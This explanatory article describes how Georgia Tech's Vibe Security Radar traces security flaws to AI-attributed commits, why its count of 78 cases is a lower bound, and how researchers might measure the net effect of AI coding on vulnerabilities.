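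Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the tracing works. Suppose a developer repairs the earlier bank query by replacing the joined strings with a parameter. The developer saves the repair as a commit, a set of changes with a message attached. The radar finds this commit through the public report of the flaw, then uses the standard tool `git blame` to see which earlier commit last changed the faulty line. It then checks that earlier commit for a sign of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.

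An earlier commit can match without having caused the flaw, since it might only have indented the line. A language model therefore reads the repair to identify the flaw, then judges whether the earlier commit caused it. Georgia Tech SSLab says in its description of the code that a first screening is about 80% precise. Another model then investigates using the project's history, but some of the 78 could still be wrong.

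The method suits flaws that consist of a bad line. If the repair only adds a missing check, there is no old line to trace, so the search has less evidence to use. Even a correct trace may not show who wrote the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that an attribution in a commit shows that an agent took part, not that it wrote the lines that matter for security, which the developer may have added by hand before committing.

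### Code that leaves no record of AI use

Far more cases probably go uncounted. Developers can replace Claude Code's attribution with any text and turn off Cursor's. Horikawa and colleagues note that the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. OpenAI's Codex leaves no trackable mark by default when run from the command line, and merging several commits into one can erase the marks that other tools leave, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A suggestion accepted in the editor usually leaves no mark.

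OpenClaw is an AI agent whose own code appears to be largely AI-written. It has had more than 300 security reports, but the radar's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Those 20 made up more than a quarter of the 74 cases confirmed at the time, so a single project strongly affects the total. Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the number detected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

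The gaps also make the radar useless for ranking tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, partly because they leave the clearest signatures, as Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*.

His team is building models that recognise AI-written code by its style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this idea on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects after removing the signatures. Agents had made about 6% of the commits in the test, and at that rate the best detector was right about only a third of the commits it flagged. A detector like this could suggest which commits to investigate, but a flag would not be enough to conclude that an agent made the commit. The detector also relied mostly on message length and change size, not on the code.

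Another approach is to search for commit messages in which developers blame a tool, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", as *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) did. This can find mistakes from tools that leave no signature, but only when a developer knows the tool caused the mistake and says so.

Zhao told The Register that the radar's count of 78 cases is a lower bound and not a ratio. Dividing it by the 46,831 security reports the radar scanned gives 0.17%, and counting only the 24% of reports with a repair the radar could trace gives about 0.7%, but neither is a good estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Many of the flaws reported in that period must have been written before coding agents existed, and a flaw without an AI signature may still have come from AI.

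### Why the totals are rising

The radar found about 18 cases over seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. The monthly rate rose roughly sevenfold, but people were also using the tools much more, so the rise doesn't show that the tools got worse. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Flaws also take time to surface, so reports from the spring may include code written the previous autumn.

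Total vulnerability reports for all code, whoever wrote it, are an even poorer guide. They had been rising since at least 2017 and began rising faster in October 2022, before AI assistants were widely used, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*. More recently, AI has become good at finding flaws. Participants in a July 2026 forum described in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) were concerned about AI tools increasing the volume of reports.

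Reports count only the flaws people find, so they can rise while the software stays the same. If released programs contain 1,000 undiscovered flaws and researchers find 5% of them in a month, they report 50. With better tools, they might find 10% and report 100. Better tools could also explain some of the radar's increase, especially if people use them on popular new projects that agents helped to build.

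### What would show a net increase

To compare AI-written code with human-written code fairly, researchers would have to look at similar tasks in the same projects and months, search both groups equally hard, and wait long enough for flaws to come to light. One practical version would trace every confirmed vulnerability introduced since agents became common, including those that people introduced, and calculate

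R = (AI share of commits that introduced a vulnerability) / (AI share of all commits).

If agents made 6% of all commits but 12% of the ones that introduced vulnerabilities, R would be 2. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) calculated a similar ratio for ordinary bugs and found it was below 1 for all three agents it examined. That is mildly reassuring, but the study looked only at the last commit to the same file before each fix, which may not have caused the bug. A similar study of vulnerabilities would need to confirm which commits introduced them. It would also need to account for commit size, because agents tend to make larger commits, and for AI code that isn't marked as such, which would otherwise count as human.

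Even a good estimate of R would not account for the amount of code. Suppose a company's developers used to make 1,000 changes a year, of which 2% introduced a vulnerability, for a total of 20. With agents, they make 2,000 changes a year, of which 1.5% introduce a vulnerability, for a total of 30. The company has more new vulnerabilities even though each change is less likely to introduce one. If the agents also repaired 15 old vulnerabilities a year that nobody would otherwise have fixed, the net increase would be 15 a year, which is less than the original 20.

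A claim about the net effect therefore needs an estimate of what the same developers would have written, and repaired, without AI. The cleanest estimate would come from randomly assigning real projects or teams to work with or without agents, then having outsiders attack the resulting code. Few companies would agree to keep half their developers away from agents for a year. Randomly assigning individual tasks would be easier, but it would miss any extra code that teams take on because agents let them write it with less effort.
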